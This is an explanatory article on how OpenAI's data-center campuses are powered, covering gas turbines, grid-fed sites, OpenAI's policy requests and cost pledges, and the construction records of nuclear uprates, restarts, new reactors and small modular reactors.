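Gas is a striking choice for a place with so much wind. Lockwood, who keeps public notes on large AI computers, writes that the developers chose Abilene for its surplus wind power, and Lancium calls its land there a "Clean Campus". OpenAI had planned to expand to 2.1 GW at Abilene but decided to put the added capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took the adjacent 900 MW site.

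### Why builders choose gas

Builders use gas mostly to avoid waiting for a grid connection. A customer that wants a gigawatt has to apply to the utility, which studies whether its lines and power stations can carry the load and often has to build new ones first. Other large customers are waiting for the same studies and equipment. Epoch AI concludes that at least three of the original seven sites use on-site gas to bypass these queues, which saves time but probably raises the cost.

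Gas plants can fit a data center's construction schedule well, as one did at Abilene. Crusoe began clearing land for the 360 MW plant in December 2024 and finished it in January 2026, 13 months later, which is far faster than any American company has built a nuclear plant. The first data center building took nearly 16 months from land clearing to full operation. Many of the turbines are adapted from aircraft engines and arrive largely assembled, so a developer can install a few at a time as the buildings go up.

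AI training can also use an early, less reliable power supply because a training run can save its progress and resume after an interruption. People using ChatGPT, however, notice an outage immediately. A developer can therefore start training on turbines alone and wait for the grid connection before running work that needs steadier power.

Gas power can face delays too, since turbines are among the shortages that the IEA blames for slowing data centers down. In April, the plan for the New Mexico site, known as Project Jupiter, was to use two natural gas microgrids, which are small local grids that can run without the main one. By the end of July, the plan had changed to up to 2.45 GW of fuel cells from the company Bloom, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*. Bloom's fuel cells also normally run on natural gas, but they convert it to electricity in a chemical reaction instead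 of burning it. This produces much less smog-forming pollution but still plenty of carbon dioxide. Cleanview found no public plan to connect the site to the grid. A large solar array is visible there in June images, but the published plans don't include an estimate of how much power it would supply.

The campus in Shackelford County will also have its own gas microgrid. Converge Digest's *OpenAI Infrastructure Tracker* lists the engine maker INNIO and the power company VoltaGrid among the partners there.

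### Port Washington and the grid-fed sites

Port Washington, on Lake Michigan north of Milwaukee, comes closest to what Altman called for. Its developer, Vantage, says 70% of the site's power will come from solar, wind and battery storage. Data Centre Magazine (2025) quotes Peter Hoeschele, OpenAI's vice president of industrial compute, saying the project will "advance zero-emission energy". The local utility, We Energies, is a partner.

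Batteries only store electricity, so the 70% has to come from solar panels and wind turbines. The campus has a planned capacity of about 1.3 GW. If it averaged 70% of that capacity, it would use about 8 TWh a year, and the 70% share from solar and wind would be 5.6 TWh. Solar and wind farms with an average capacity factor of 30% would need a combined capacity of about 2.1 GW to produce that much. This is a large building program, but an ordinary one for the industry. On a still winter night, the campus will depend on the rest of the grid's supply, which in Wisconsin includes a lot of gas and coal.

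No one can yet check whether the utility will deliver the promised power mix, because the site is still under construction. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Wisconsin* reports that two of the four buildings were about half roofed in late July, and Baxtel gives completion dates in the second half of 2028.

In Saline Township, near Ann Arbor, the utility DTE Energy will supply all the campus's power. It plans to use existing transmission lines and a new battery system that the project pays for, according to TechInformed. DTE expects to be able to serve the full load by December 2027. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Michigan* estimates that the campus itself will take another year.

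Both utilities have nuclear power in their supply. DTE owns the Fermi 2 reactor on Lake Erie, and We Energies buys electricity from the two reactors at Point Beach, up the shore from Port Washington. The two campuses will draw some nuclear power indirectly, as Abilene already does from the Texas grid. But those reactors already run at close to full output whenever they can, so they can't produce much more when a data center opens nearby. The extra electricity has to come from other plants, often gas, unless the utility builds something new. If OpenAI took a larger share of an old reactor's output, less would be left for other customers.

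### What OpenAI has agreed to since February

In the same week as Altman's interview, OpenAI announced a data center deal in India with the Tata Group. It agreed to become the first customer of HyperVault, the data center business of Tata Consultancy Services, starting with 100 MW and possibly growing to 1 GW. The first stage has less capacity than a single building at Abilene. India generates most of its electricity from coal, so how clean the site's power is will depend on the electricity Tata contracts for.

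OpenAI has since made far larger commitments in the United States. In July 2026 it announced Project Camellia in Effingham County, Georgia, which it is designing and developing itself. OpenAI's *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* describes a contract with the utility Georgia Power for 3.2 GW, to be delivered in phases between 2028 and 2032. The Effingham Herald's *OpenAI Data Center Moves Forward* reports that regulators had approved the power contract by late August and that the county was due to review the site plan in September.

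Georgia Power is a part owner of the Vogtle nuclear station, which has the newest reactors in the country, so this campus too will draw some nuclear power through the grid. But the utility's proposed expansion in Effingham County would add two gas-fired combined-cycle units to its Plant McIntosh, according to the Effingham Herald's *Friday Public Hearing to Address Data Center Power Plant Expansion*. Each unit burns gas in a turbine and uses the waste heat to drive a second, steam-powered one, which gets more electricity from the same fuel. Georgia has many other data centers on the way, so the new units wouldn't supply OpenAI alone.

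The Pike County campus would be larger than the original seven sites combined. In August, OpenAI (2026) announced a 20-year lease for about 8 GW of IT power there. SB Energy will build, own and operate the campus. The first 800 MW should arrive in 2028, largely over existing grid infrastructure. OpenAI says the campus will then need new power plants, "including natural gas generation". SB Energy (2026) promises at least 10 GW of new generation, and gas accounts for 9.2 GW of the plan. The US Department of Energy says Japan will provide $33.3 billion for the gas plants under a trade agreement, and Baxtel reports that the US government will own them.

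The Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant enriched uranium at the site until 2001, first for American defense programs and later for commercial reactors. None of the announced plans includes a new reactor. Six months after telling an Indian audience that the world should move quickly to nuclear or wind and solar, Altman endorsed a campus that would run mostly on gas. Timing is the most likely reason for the lack of nuclear power, because OpenAI wants capacity from 2028 and nobody could finish several gigawatts of new reactors by then. Timing doesn't explain the small role of wind and solar, which developers can build much sooner, but a campus running day and night would need a great deal of storage or backup to rely on them.

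Most of the gas capacity is still only planned. Ohio regulators are considering a first plant of 1.7 GW, which could emit more than 9 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Huge gas power plant and data center planned in southern Ohio* (2026). Its developer hopes to start construction in early 2027 and to begin operating the plant in stages from the third quarter of 2028. The full campus also needs a new high-voltage line about 50 miles long, which the state has not yet approved. In July, state environmental officials sent back a water-quality filing as incomplete.

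Under the lease, OpenAI starts paying only as finished capacity becomes available, so it doesn't have to pay for buildings that are never built. Local terms are also unsettled. On 18 November, Pike County (2026) published proposed terms for up to 17 data center buildings and asked residents to comment before making a definitive agreement with SB Energy.

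## Policy papers and pledges: what OpenAI asks for and promises

When Altman said "we need to move", he left open who would build the new power plants and who would pay for them. OpenAI has addressed both questions in written proposals to the US government and pledges to the communities around its data centers. In the proposals, it mostly asks for faster permits and public financing. In the pledges, it promises to protect other people from higher electricity bills, though its most detailed pledge doesn't cover most of the sites it plans to use.

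### Altman's views before New Delhi

Altman has favored nuclear power for years. In a January 2019 interview with Tyler Cowen for Conversations with Tyler, he called it "by far, the safest form of energy humanity has ever created". He blamed its unpopularity on the image of the mushroom cloud and on people's poor sense of risk. People breathe coal smoke all day, he said, but would march against nuclear energy forever if a meltdown killed three people. He also called it much safer than solar panels, because installers fall off roofs. The usual estimates of deaths per unit of electricity show that nuclear is safer than coal but about as safe as solar.

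He was also already optimistic about fusion. He expected that within the next decade a machine would produce more energy than it consumed. But he warned that it might not be economical, and that the first commercial plant could come ten or more years after the first success.

In an October 2025 interview for Conversations with Tyler, Tyler Cowen asked Altman what would most likely ease the electricity shortage in the short term. "Short-term, natural gas," Altman answered. In the long term he expected fusion and solar to dominate. Cowen worried that people would reject fusion as long as it was called nuclear power, and Altman joked, "Did I say the word nuclear?" Altman thought fusion might struggle if it cost the same as gas, but that people would adopt it very fast at a tenth of the price.

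Four months later in New Delhi, he left out gas, added wind and said "nuclear" instead of "fusion". The joke suggests that he knows how differently the two words sound, which is a small reason to think he meant fission, or both, in February. The omission of gas matters more, because in October gas was his answer for the short term and he gave a different one for the long term. In February he said "very quickly" about a list that included solar but not gas. His answer to Cowen better describes the power plants that OpenAI's partners are building.

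### Requests to Washington

An OpenAI policy paper from November 2024 covered all three sources Altman named in February 2026. In it, OpenAI (2024) proposed "AI Economic Zones", where state and federal governments would speed up permits for solar arrays and wind farms and make it easier to restart unused nuclear reactors. In return, states could require developers to set aside some of the new computing power for local use. The company also wanted a national program to build power lines and gas pipelines, according to Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI pitches AI economic zones for data center permitting*.

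In June 2025, OpenAI told a House of Representatives working group that the country needed "natural gas, nuclear, renewables, and geothermal", according to Nextgov's *Inside OpenAI’s wishlist for the House AI-Energy working group* (2025). OpenAI said each held long-term promise for "clean, dispatchable baseload capacity". Operators can turn up dispatchable plants when they need more power. Wind and solar farms aren't dispatchable without storage, and gas plants aren't clean unless they capture their carbon dioxide. OpenAI seems to have chosen the list to avoid alienating any part of the energy industry.

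OpenAI came closest to a nuclear policy in *Electrons Are Destiny* (September 2025), where it complained that China had 33 reactors under construction and the United States had none. The paper's priorities for new technology included fusion, small modular reactors and other advanced fission designs, along with geothermal power, long-duration batteries and new solar materials. OpenAI wanted federal loan programs to favor AI-linked projects that used these technologies, and easier approval for data centers that ran on them.

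For equipment it needed sooner, OpenAI asked the government to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets officials move certain orders ahead of others. The request included gas turbines, transformers, batteries and solar technology. These are in short supply, so putting AI first would make other buyers wait longer, including utilities that need to replace old equipment, and data centers' electricity bills would not reflect the effects of those delays.

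OpenAI proposed its largest target on 27 October 2025, ten days after Altman's conversation with Cowen. In a letter to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2025), urged the government to aim for 100 GW of new generating capacity a year. The United States had added 51 GW in 2024 and China 429 GW, a difference Lehane called the "electron gap". The new capacity would supply the whole country, including AI, and replace retiring plants. Each year's 100 GW would equal about 8% of existing American capacity.

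The target is for capacity, so the amount of electricity depends heavily on the kind of plant. Reactors totaling 100 GW would produce about 790 TWh a year at a capacity factor of 90%, while the same capacity of solar farms would produce about 220 TWh at 25%. The reactors added in one year would more than cover the 59 GW of continuous output that the IEA's forecast implies for new data centers worldwide by 2030, but the solar farms would cover less than half. The kind of plant also matters in the comparison with China, because most of the capacity China added in 2024 was solar and wind.

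Lehane didn't say how much of the 100 GW should come from each source. He cited gas and solar projects at OpenAI's own sites. He mentioned nuclear power only in an example about permits, praising the Energy Department for exempting some very small reactors on federal land from lengthy environmental reviews. He mentioned neither fusion nor wind, although Altman had just named fusion as one of the two long-term winners. The Trump administration's hostility to wind power may explain why wind had dropped out since 2024.

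He asked Congress to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers, servers and grid equipment. He also wanted grants, loans or loan guarantees for American manufacturers, and federal financing for transmission lines. One such line had taken 13 years to complete. He wrote that regulators should speed up environmental permits and connect large customers to the grid early if they agree to use less power when it is scarce. OpenAI's *Seizing the AI opportunity*, a post about the letter, described the 100 GW as a joint national project of the government and the private sector. In OpenAI's plan, then, private companies build most of the plants while the government clears obstacles and carries some of the financial risk.

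On 5 November 2026, OpenAI asked Congress to restore and expand tax incentives for clean electricity, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses* (2026). Of OpenAI's requests, this is the closest to Altman's February remark. In July 2025, Congress had decided to end the credits for wind and solar early, while treating nuclear more generously. Restoring them would make it cheaper to build the wind and solar power Altman called for.

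### Nuclear policy in the United States and India

The American and Indian governments had both decided to expand nuclear power before Altman spoke. On 23 May 2025, President Trump signed four executive orders to raise American nuclear capacity from about 100 GW to 400 GW by 2050, with ten large reactors under construction by 2030. The orders gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission at most 18 months to decide on an application for a new reactor. India had under 9 GW of nuclear capacity and was aiming for 100 GW by 2047. In December 2025, two months before Altman's visit, its parliament passed a law that lets private companies build, own and run nuclear plants, previously a state monopoly, and reduces equipment suppliers' liability after an accident.

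One of the American orders directed the Department of Energy to use advanced reactors to power AI data centers at its own sites. OpenAI says the Pike County campus in Ohio, which it leased 15 months later, is partly on land the department controls, but the power plants planned for the campus burn gas.

### The January pledge to pay

OpenAI made its first general promise about electricity costs on 20 January 2026, a month before the New Delhi interview. Data centers had by then become a political problem. In December 2025, a group of Democratic senators opened an investigation into data centers' effect on household bills, and Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on building more, according to Bisnow's *OpenAI Pledges To Foot Bill For Generating New Power*. In January, the White House and governors of both parties pressed the largest US grid operator to make technology companies pay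 for new power plants. Microsoft promised to cover its costs a week before OpenAI made its promise.

In *Stargate Community* (2026), OpenAI committed to "paying our own way on energy" and promised that its data centers wouldn't raise local electricity prices. The commitment applies to every Stargate site, including those that partners build. Depending on the site, the project may pay for its own power plants and batteries or pay a utility for new plants and lines.

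A utility normally recovers the cost of a new plant from all its customers over several decades, through rates that a state commission approves. If the plant is mainly for one large customer, the commission can approve a separate rate under which that customer pays for it. OpenAI's partners in Wisconsin proposed such a rate for the Port Washington campus, with the developers underwriting all the investment in power infrastructure. In Michigan, where the utility will use its existing plants, the project pays for the batteries and a share of the grid's fixed costs. In Milam County, Texas, SB Energy plans to fund and build enough generation and storage to supply most of the campus's power.

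In all three cases the partners or the project pay up front, and OpenAI presumably repays them through its rent. This makes little difference to the neighbors as long as they don't have to pay. The Michigan arrangement is the hardest to judge, because a campus that uses existing plants can lower everyone's share of the fixed costs but also uses up spare capacity that the utility may later have to replace.

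The pledge is a web page, and the people it is meant to protect have no contract with OpenAI. They have to rely on state regulators, who can enforce the rates and conditions they approve. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says It Will Pay for Energy Upgrades at Stargate Sites* (2026) noted that many details of both OpenAI's and Microsoft's plans were unclear. In August 2026, OpenAI's head of computing technology, Ruddarraju (2026), repeated the principle in a letter to the governor of Texas and offered to work with the state's legislature and utility commission, which could turn it into binding rules.

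Most of the computing power OpenAI was using in January was also outside Stargate. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, put the total at 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, Bisnow reports. Abilene was the only Stargate site running, and Oracle counted 200 MW there in April. Roughly nine tenths of OpenAI's capacity was therefore in other data centers, many of them Microsoft's. OpenAI says Microsoft's own pledge applies to the campuses Microsoft builds for OpenAI.

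### Using less power when the grid is strained

On 2 November 2026, the day before the US midterm elections, OpenAI announced the Grid Protectors Program. *Introducing the Grid Protectors Program* promises that OpenAI will work with utilities on arrangements for its future campuses to use less electricity during cold snaps, heat waves and other emergencies.

Utilities build enough plants and lines for the few hours a year when demand is highest, and much of that equipment is little used the rest of the time. A customer who can cut back during peak hours reduces how much the utility has to build. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it was designing systems to take training runs offline at short notice. A data center can also move work to another region or switch to batteries. Switching to gas or diesel generators also relieves the grid but adds to local air pollution.

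The program starts with the planned campus in Effingham County, Georgia, where OpenAI has agreed to provide up to 1,000 MW of flexible demand, a little under a third of the 3.2 GW the campus has contracted for. If Georgia Power called for the full 1,000 MW for 100 hours in a year, the campus would give up 0.1 TWh, about half a percent of the almost 20 TWh it would otherwise use that year at 70% of capacity. The utility might then avoid building a gigawatt of plants that it needed only for those hours.

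This is a change from how data centers have usually operated. In *OpenAI pledges data center power cuts* (Geman, 2026), John McCarrick, OpenAI's head of energy policy, recalled a meeting about a year earlier where another large company was still defending "the five nines", meaning availability 99.999% of the time, or about five minutes of downtime a year. He didn't think anybody was defending that standard now.

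The Georgia promise is the easiest of OpenAI's pledges to enforce because it is part of a power contract. EconoTimes reports that the contract lets Georgia Power cut deliveries during high demand without waiting for OpenAI to volunteer. At other campuses, OpenAI and the local utility still have to agree on how much to cut, how quickly and for how long. The program covers only campuses that OpenAI develops directly.

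Regulators may eventually require the same of everyone. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has told grid operators to justify or reform how they connect large customers, and Geman writes that its demands include provisions to promote flexible data centers. A Senate permitting bill would explicitly let states make occasional power cuts a condition of grid service.

### The November commitments and the leased sites

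Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. Many of them had campaigned for curbs on data centers, and voters also approved dozens of local measures to limit AI infrastructure (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*). Two days later, OpenAI published its most detailed commitments in *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure*. The company says it was preparing them before the vote (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI says it will protect local resources and report on the impact*). That is easy to believe, since the main promise dates from January and a national policy blueprint takes more than two days to write, but the election still gave OpenAI a strong reason to publish when it did.

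OpenAI promised to cover the full cost of electricity and related infrastructure at future US campuses that it owns and operates. It also promised to provide financial assurances before major spending begins, to protect other customers if it delays, shrinks or cancels a project. It said it would publish each site's electricity and water use, report on its progress every year and stop asking officials to sign broad nondisclosure agreements. Each campus will have its own written "local compact". The same day, Google made a similar promise about electricity costs for a $17 billion data center in Wyoming. Anthropic had made one in February.

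The phrase "owns and operates" excludes most of OpenAI's plans. In October 2025, Altman told Cowen, "We don't operate our own data centers", so the pledge would have covered nothing then. Effingham County is the only OpenAI development among the nine American sites in the table above, and its 3.2 GW is about a seventh of the roughly 23 GW planned across all nine.

The biggest exclusion is the Pike County campus (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*). The November pledge doesn't apply there because SB Energy will own and operate the campus. Besides the yearly energy figures, OpenAI has promised an Ohio Community Compact for the area. It is still working out the compact with residents and has said only that it will turn its principles into "specific, public measures" as the project advances. OpenAI and SB Energy have also jointly committed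 $6 million to childcare in the county.

The January pledge covers leased Stargate sites, but the November promise of financial assurances does not. Those assurances matter most if a project fails. OpenAI could fairly answer that a tenant can't sign the utility contract for a building it doesn't own. But these campuses depend on OpenAI as their customer, so it could make the same protections a condition of its leases.

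OpenAI's policy blueprint asks state utility commissions to require financial assurances from all large electricity customers, and proposes ways for governments to recover tax benefits from developers who break their commitments. These rules would bind Oracle, Vantage and SB Energy as well as OpenAI if states adopted them, so it would matter much less that OpenAI can rewrite its pledge.

### Who bears the risk

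Critics fear that the public will pay for data centers through higher electricity bills. The most obvious danger is that a data center will close before the power plants built for it are paid off. Suppose a utility spends $3 billion on plants for a campus and expects to recover the money evenly over 30 years, but the campus closes after 15. The utility still has $1.5 billion to recover, which is $1,500 each if it has a million other customers. A deposit or bank guarantee from the data center can protect those customers, but only if it is large enough and lasts until the plants are paid off.

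OpenAI replies that households shouldn't subsidize a campus, and that a campus can save them money. Georgia Power projects that its contracts with large customers and expected growth will save other customers about $950 million a year from 2029, or at least $15 a month for a typical household, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Grid Protectors Program to Ease Strain on U.S. Power Grid* (2026). The IEA likewise points out that large, steady customers share fixed costs. That reasoning is sound, but the figure is a forecast for all of the utility's large customers together, and it depends on them arriving and staying, because otherwise fewer people would share the same fixed costs.

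A campus can also raise other people's bills while paying its own in full. Where power plants sell into a wholesale market, extra demand can push up the price for every buyer. If a region uses 200 TWh a year and a new campus raises the average price by $2 per megawatt-hour, the other customers pay about $400 million more. New plants built at the same time can cancel out the increase, so it matters whether they start running before the data center does.

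The financing of the Ohio campus gives the critics some support. Patrizio (2026), in *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center*, reports that Nvidia first considered guaranteeing as much as $250 billion for it, then reduced the figure to less than $120 billion. The guarantee doesn't protect electricity customers. If professional investors want that much protection against an OpenAI default, a utility commission has good reason to ask for some too.

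Taxpayers face a separate risk because OpenAI's pledges are about electricity bills, while the tax credits, grants and loan guarantees it has requested would come from the federal budget. In Pike County, the US government is due to own the gas plants, so it could be left with several gigawatts of capacity and no obvious buyer if the campus shrinks. Altman told Cowen in October 2025 that the federal government is in effect "the insurer of last resort" for anything that gets big enough. He expected this to be true of AI, but didn't want the government to become the insurer of first resort.

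## Construction records: how fast nuclear, wind, solar and gas plants are built

Altman said the world must move "very quickly", but some of the plants he named take far longer to build than others. A solar farm usually takes a year or two, while the two newest American reactors each took more than ten. Upgrading existing nuclear plants or reopening retired ones can provide extra power sooner, but only a few gigawatts.

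### Keeping reactors open and raising their output

The fastest nuclear option is to keep existing reactors open. American reactors start with a 40-year license, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can extend by 20 years at a time. The owner has to show that it can manage the aging of parts that are hard to replace, such as the steel vessel around the core, which radiation slowly makes brittle. Pacific Gas and Electric planned to close its two reactors at Diablo Canyon in California, about 2.2 GW in all, in 2024 and 2025. In 2022 the state legislature voted to keep them open until 2029 and 2030 and offered a loan of up to $1.4 billion. Both reactors ran past their original closing dates.

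California kept existing reactors open with a loan worth less than a twentieth of what the two new reactors at Vogtle cost. This preserved about as much capacity as Georgia gained from the new reactors, but it didn't add to the supply.

Owners can get more power from a reactor by upgrading it, which is called an "uprate". They may fit a better turbine, which makes more electricity from the same steam, or get the regulator's permission to run the reactor at a higher heat output. Crews can do much of the work while the reactor is shut for refueling, and the plant already has a site, staff and power lines.

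The largest such project began in October 2026, when Google signed a 20-year contract with Constellation, the owner of the most American reactors. The upgrades will add 890 MW at 11 reactors before the end of 2032, according to *Why we're backing America's existing nuclear plants* (Corio, 2026). Constellation expects to finish the first upgrade by 2028 and to invest more than $4.3 billion, according to *Google and Oracle deals support long-term US plant operations* (World Nuclear News, 2026). That is about $4,800 per kilowatt, a good price for nuclear power.

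But uprates can add only a limited amount of power to each reactor. Google's deal averages about 80 MW per reactor. The Department of Energy's national goal for uprates and restarts together is 5 GW by 2030, less than a third of the roughly 16 GW that OpenAI's nine American sites would draw.

### Restarting closed plants

Reactor restarts have less of a track record. No commercial reactor is known to have generated electricity again after its owner began decommissioning it, according to the Associated Press's *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (2026). Owners are now trying this at three American plants, totaling 2.25 GW, with up to $4.4 billion in federal loans. All three closed before their licenses ran out, largely because their electricity was too expensive for the market at the time.

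Todd Allen, a nuclear engineer at the University of Michigan, compares restarting a closed nuclear plant to getting a car back on the road after it has sat idle for a few years. The plant's owner has to rehire and retrain operators, inspect and repair the equipment, find fuel and persuade the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to restore the operating license. Allen considers this complicated but relatively straightforward.

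The Palisades plant in Michigan, an 805 MW reactor that closed in May 2022, is the furthest along. Holtec bought it to dismantle it and removed the fuel within weeks, but soon decided to reopen it. The company got a $1.5 billion federal loan in 2024 and hoped to generate power by the end of 2025. It began loading fuel only at the end of August 2026, then stopped in September because a fuel assembly (a bundle of fuel rods) had tilted after the loading machine let go of it. Engineers designed and built a machine to retrieve it in two weeks.

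In late October the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, visited the Palisades plant and said it might restart by the end of November, according to Carmody and Smith (2026), in *Historic Palisades nuclear plant restart may only be weeks away*. The plant did not restart by then. On 30 November, Holtec announced that it had reached "cold shutdown", a step towards restarting, World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026) reports. In cold shutdown, all 204 fuel assemblies are in place, the reactor's lid is on and the coolant is still below 93°C. Holtec must still test the safety systems, heat and pressurize the coolant, start a chain reaction, connect the generator to the grid and raise the power in steps. The project is about a year late, a short delay by the industry's standards.

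The Crane plant in Pennsylvania matters more to AI because Microsoft has agreed to buy its output for 20 years. It is the Three Mile Island reactor that was not damaged in the 1979 partial meltdown, and it closed in 2019. *Three Mile Island restart closes in on NRC approval* (Acharya, 2026) reports that the plant's owner, Constellation, first planned to reopen the 835 MW reactor in 2028 but now aims to produce power before the end of 2027. Industrial Info Resources' *Constellation's Deal with Google to Boost Nuclear Capacity* counts about $1.6 billion of restart work among Constellation's projects. If that is all for Crane, as seems likely, the restart costs about $1,900 per kilowatt.

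Crane also needed new rights to connect to the grid. World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026) reports that in June 2026 federal regulators let Constellation transfer 760 MW of connection rights from another of its plants, in Philadelphia. By late September the NRC had finished its environmental review and found no significant impact, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026).

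The third plant, Duane Arnold in Iowa, shows how much the market has changed. It closed in August 2020, two months ahead of schedule, after a storm damaged it. Replacing its power with cheaper sources, including wind, was supposed to save customers $300 million. Google has now agreed to buy the plant's power, and its owner, NextEra, aims to restart it in early 2029.

Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objects that these reactors were designed for the weather of the 1970s, and that storms and floods have since become worse. He thinks the owners could make them safe but aren't spending enough to do it. The storm at Duane Arnold partly supports his argument. Even if all three restarts succeed, owners could restart few other reactors, because crews have already dismantled the key parts of most other closed American reactors.

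### What happened at Vogtle

Adding more than a few gigawatts of nuclear power will require new reactors, and the most recent American example is discouraging. When Georgia approved two new reactors at Vogtle in 2009, the plan was to spend $14 billion and start them in 2016 and 2017, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Vogtle Unit 3 Has Started Commercial Operations. What’s Next for the AP1000?*. They started in July 2023 and April 2024. Inside Climate News' *Two Years After Completion, Plant Vogtle Still Looms Over the Nuclear Debate* gives the final cost as $36.8 billion, while the Atlanta Journal-Constitution puts it at around $35 billion. At the higher figure, the reactors' 2.2 GW of capacity cost nearly $17,000 per kilowatt.

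Before building a large reactor, a company needs an approved design, a site and a license. It also has to order the biggest steel parts years ahead, since few factories in the world can forge a reactor vessel. After these steps, it pours the concrete under the reactor, and the industry usually measures construction time from that point. The builders at Vogtle poured that concrete in 2013 after several years of preparation, and each reactor took over ten more years to finish.

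The reactors were the first American AP1000s, a Westinghouse design. Workers were supposed to assemble them quickly from large factory-made modules, but this "did not pan out" (Fortune, 2023). The modules arrived with defects, and there were wiring problems and faulty components. Westinghouse had promised to cover many of the cost overruns but couldn't, and it went bankrupt in 2017. The owners of a similar pair of reactors in South Carolina abandoned the project that year after spending billions, while Vogtle's owners continued building.

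Some people in the industry blame the regulator. The American Nuclear Society's *Root cause of Vogtle and VC Summer delays* argues that the NRC changed the rules in 2009, when it required new designs to withstand the impact of an aircraft, that the revised AP1000 design didn't win approval until December 2011, and that the delay was predictable from that day. This probably explains part of the late start, but not bad wiring. The NRC also approved nearly 200 changes to the license while Vogtle was being built and started up, according to *NRC Renews Westinghouse AP1000 Design Certification Through 2066* (2026). So many changes suggest the builders began before they had a design they could build.

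Georgia's electricity customers paid for much of this in advance. Between 2009 and 2024, some households paid a total of more than $1,000 in monthly surcharges. A typical household's bill then rose by about $15 a month to cover the remaining costs. That increase happens to be about what Georgia Power now projects such a household will save from 2029 because of data centers and other large customers.

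### Why China builds faster

Builders poured the first concrete for Zhangzhou 1, a reactor of about 1.1 GW on China's southeast coast, in October 2019. It began commercial operation on 1 January 2025, a little over five years later and in half the time either new reactor at Vogtle took. More than 30 reactors are under construction in China, and they cost an eighth as much as Vogtle, according to Inside Climate News. That would be about $2,100 per kilowatt. The ratio is approximate because it depends on exchange rates and Chinese companies' own accounts, but the gap is too large for accounting alone to explain.

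China was slower with its first AP1000, at Sanmen, which took about nine years, from 2009 to 2018, and finished several years late. That delay suggests that much of Vogtle's trouble came from building a new design for the first time, which is slow almost everywhere. South Korean companies also ran late at Barakah in the United Arab Emirates, where they built four reactors. The first was due in 2017 but entered service in 2021, nearly nine years after its first concrete was poured. The fourth followed in 2024.

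The main difference is that China kept ordering reactors of a few standard designs, often several at one site, so a welding crew that finished one could do the same job on the next. Factories with steady orders can justify large forges and specialist staff. After Vogtle, American workers moved to other jobs because nobody had ordered another reactor.

Financing widens the gap. Suppose a plant costs $10 billion in labor and materials. If the builder borrows $1 billion a year for ten years at 8% interest, it owes about $14.5 billion when the plant opens. If it borrows $2 billion a year for five years at 3%, it owes about $10.6 billion. Chinese reactor builders pay less interest because they are state-controlled companies that can borrow at low rates and because they finish sooner. Chinese wages are also lower, and American reforms won't change that.

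American officials are trying to copy what they can. In October 2026 the NRC renewed its approval of the AP1000 until 2066 and included the changes it had already reviewed for Vogtle, so the next applicant needn't request them again. In June the Department of Energy conditionally offered $17.5 billion in loans for the components with the longest lead times, enough for up to ten AP1000s. Westinghouse expects early ordering to save up to three years per project, according to World Nuclear News' *US federal loan to jumpstart AP1000 reactor supply chain* (2026).

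The US and South Korean governments have also outlined a plan for eight large reactors, with $100 billion for construction and $20 billion in reserve (World Nuclear News, *USA, South Korea targeting six AP1000 and two APR1400 units*, 2026). The reactors would total about 9.4 GW, which puts the budget at about $10,600 per kilowatt, excluding interest and the reserve. The two countries haven't named the sites yet. A developer called The Nuclear Company has proposed another six AP1000s in Kentucky (Patel, *The Nuclear Company Proposes 6.6-GW AP1000 Nuclear Campus in Kentucky*, 2026).

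None of these reactors is under construction. If early ordering does save three years, a repeat of Vogtle would take about seven years, so a builder that poured concrete in 2029 would finish in 2036. To finish sooner, American crews, who haven't built a reactor since 2024, would have to build as fast as Chinese crews do.

### Small modular reactors

Small modular reactors are meant to avoid Vogtle's problems. A company that makes dozens of identical 300 MW reactors in a factory should learn faster than one that builds two large ones on site, and each small reactor needs a smaller loan. But small reactors lose economies of scale. Each still needs a control room, guards and a thick containment building, while generating less than a third as much electricity as an AP1000. The factory savings therefore have to be large just to match a big reactor's cost per unit of electricity, and they come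 only after many orders.

The first serious American attempt was a 462 MW plant that NuScale and a group of Utah utilities planned in Idaho for around 2030. They canceled it in November 2023, before construction began, after their cost estimate rose from $5.3 billion to $9.3 billion, or about $20,000 per kilowatt.

The leading Western project is at Darlington, Ontario, where the provincial power company is building the first of four 300 MW reactors. The company originally hoped to finish the first in 2028 and now expects to finish it in 2030. The four have a budget of 20.9 billion Canadian dollars, or about 17,400 per kilowatt, roughly as expensive as other first-of-a-kind nuclear plants. China's 210 MW gas-cooled plant at Shidao Bay, an unusual small design, was also slow to build, taking from 2012 to 2023.

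Kairos Power is pursuing a reactor of about 50 MW in Tennessee with Google's backing. TerraPower, which Bill Gates founded, is developing a 345 MW reactor in Wyoming, slightly over the usual limit for a "small" reactor. Both use coolants other than water, so neither can simply copy existing plants. A few small reactors will probably run in North America by the early 2030s. But the case for them depends on what the tenth or twentieth costs, and nobody will know that until well after 2030.

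### What the technology companies have bought

Headlines often add up every nuclear deal as if it meant new power. The largest contracts are mostly for electricity that reactors already produce.

| Buyer | Source | MW | New power? | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Crane, Pennsylvania | 835 | Yes, restart | By end of 2027 |
| Google | Constellation upgrades | 890 | Yes | 2028 to 2032 |
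| Google | Constellation's existing reactors | 2,700 | No | 15-year contract |
| Google | Duane Arnold, Iowa | Over 600 | Yes, restart | Early 2029 |
| Google | Kairos Power | 50 at first, up to 500 | Yes, small reactors | 2030 to 2035 |
| Amazon | Susquehanna, Pennsylvania | 1,920 | No | In stages to 2032 |
| Amazon | Calvert Cliffs upgrade, Maryland | 190 | Yes | 20-year contract |
| Amazon | X-energy | 320 at first, 5,000 hoped for | Yes, small reactors | Early 2030s to 2039 |
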